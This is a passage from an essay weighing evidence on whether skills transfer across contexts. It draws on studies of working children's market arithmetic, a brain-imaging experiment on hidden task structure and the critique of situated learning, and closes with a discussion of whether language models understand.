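The last two problems also required more steps, so unfamiliarity doesn't explain the whole decline. The children also used pen and paper more often, with the share rising from 4% for goods from their own stall to 41% for two goods priced in an unfamiliar way and 58% for sums with no context. Many had used shortcuts when calculating in their heads, such as turning 11 × 43 into 10 × 43 + 43, but on paper they relied more on school methods, which they had not mastered.

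The schoolchildren had the opposite difficulty. In one problem, children had to work out how much money a boy had left after taking 200 rupees to the market and buying two vegetables. Without pen and paper, 36% of the market children solved it on their first attempt, compared with 1% of the schoolchildren. Paying for correct answers did not improve either group's results, nor did reducing the market children's stress improve theirs.

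The study's title is stronger than some of its results. When the researchers read out sums with the same numbers with and without a concrete setting, market children got 72% right with the setting and 64% without it. This eight-point gap is much smaller than the gap between their accuracy in sales and on the school division test. The larger gap is partly due to a change of operation, because the sales mostly needed multiplication, addition and subtraction. The children also struggled with division when the researchers asked the questions aloud.

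### Scenes that share a hidden structure

Working children differ from other children in many ways, so comparing them can't show exactly what transfers. Vaidya, Jones and colleagues (2021), in *Neural representation of abstract task structure during generalization*, controlled what participants learned. On each trial, a participant saw an item below a background scene and chose whether to sell the item. A sale could win or lose points, with odds that depended on the kind of item and the scene. The nine scenes belonged to three hidden groups, and each kind of item had the same value in every scene of a group.

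1. Participants learned the values of hands, foods and leaves in all nine scenes, which gave them enough information to work out the groups.
2. They then learned the values of faces, animals and objects, but in only one scene from each group.
3. Finally, they judged faces, animals and objects in the other six scenes, with no feedback.

The participants who had brain scans were right 96% of the time on their first try at a new combination, compared with the 50% expected from guessing. They must have inferred that a value learned in one scene also applied to the others in its group. But the researchers scanned only people who had passed an earlier round. About half of all participants passed in the first session, and about three-quarters had passed by the third. The instructions also strongly encouraged participants to look for a hidden link between scenes, so the experiment shows that people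 can make this inference but doesn't establish that they usually do.

Participants took about four seconds to give their first answer to a new combination and about one second to give later ones, so they were probably still working out the values when the test began. For 12 of the 16 participants, the model that best fitted the response times had a separate state for each scene and a shared state for each group. The brain scans were consistent with this model. Activity patterns in parts of the frontal and parietal cortex reflected the hidden groups, while those in a visual area reflected the individual scenes.

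### Whether the failures were overstated

Situated learning is the idea that much of what people learn is specific to the setting in which they learn it. *Debate Over How Children Learn is Reignited* (Viadero, 1996) reports a critique of this idea by the cognitive scientists John Anderson, Lynne Reder and Herbert Simon. They argued that cases like that of the Brazilian vendors show at most that some skills learned at work don't carry over to school, not that school arithmetic is useless at work. In fact, *Candy Selling and Math Learning* (2017) reports that candy sellers who had been to school used limited parts of their school mathematics when selling.

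Anderson, Reder and Simon also gave examples of successful transfer, including one in which an abstract explanation helped children adjust to a new situation. In an experiment that Charles Judd described in 1908, children threw darts at a target under 12 inches of water. Some had first learned how water bends light. Both groups did equally well at that depth, but the children who knew the principle did much better when the target was only 4 inches down.

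If skills belong to whole activities, students should learn them in realistic settings. MAA's *A Critique of Situated Cognition* summarises the reply that people often learn better by first practising the parts separately. Orchestral musicians, for example, need to practise both alone and together, but spend more time practising alone. In a companion paper, *Applications and Misapplications of Cognitive Psychology to Mathematics Education*, Anderson, Reder and Simon defend breaking knowledge into parts and teaching those parts outside their usual setting.

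### Which thesis the human evidence supports

The evidence for the weak thesis is very good. Even adults who have learned an abstract rule can be distracted by familiar details. In *Object Bias Disrupts Rule-Based Generalization in Adults Across Domains*, Orticio and Christie taught people a rule for sequences and then asked them to choose between new sequences. Participants often chose a sequence that contained a familiar item over one that followed the rule.

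The middle thesis is also well supported, since the same child in Recife used different methods for 35 × 4 in the street and on paper. But the child may have represented the number 35 in the same way both times, so a difference in method doesn't show that every representation differs. The experiment with hidden groups of scenes suggests that people can have shared and context-specific representations at once.

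The strong thesis conflicts with several of these results. In Delhi, schoolchildren who had almost never handled a sale took part in a pretend market with pen and paper and no time limit. They got between 51% and 69% of the transactions right, mostly with school methods. In a later version, with a time limit and no paper, only 10% gave the correct change. So they could apply their arithmetic to sales, but too slowly for a real market.

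A defender of the strong thesis could reply that the pretend market was just another school exercise, that selling potatoes at a new price is the same practice as selling them at the old one, and that the nine scenes were all part of one computer task. Some of these replies may be right, but the thesis then needs a way to tell practices apart that doesn't depend on the results. Otherwise every successful transfer would show that the two activities were really one practice, and no experiment could count against the thesis.

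### Language models as outsiders to the game

In *Asymmetric Communication*, the computer scientist Enzo Fenoglio applies a version of the strong thesis to language models. On this view, a model produces text that people can use in a language-game, but it doesn't take part in the game. People can judge its answer wrong, but the model has not made a mistake of its own, because it never committed itself to anything.

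Fenoglio thinks more capable models would not change this, because understanding depends on having a position in a practice, not on ability. On this view, no test of behaviour could show that a model understands. He leaves open whether future institutions could give AI systems such a position.

He also considers the objection that a model could understand by building a rich internal model of the world that keeps only what matters for its task. He replies that designers choose the task, so people still decide what matters and what counts as correct.

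A better objection is that someone can have a skill without the standing to use it. A surgeon who loses her licence may no longer operate, but she still knows how. Fenoglio could answer that the surgeon acquired her skill as a member of a practice, but where she acquired it doesn't stop it from working elsewhere. If a model's standing doesn't depend on how capable it is, standing also can't explain why one model extends addition to longer numbers and another doesn't.

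Fenoglio may therefore be right that only people are responsible for what models write, but that would not show whether a model's competence transfers. Experiments on internal states are more relevant to that question. Function vectors change with the format of the prompt, which supports the middle thesis for the models tested. However, some attention heads produce the name of the task whether the prompt gives instructions or examples, which counts against the strong thesis.
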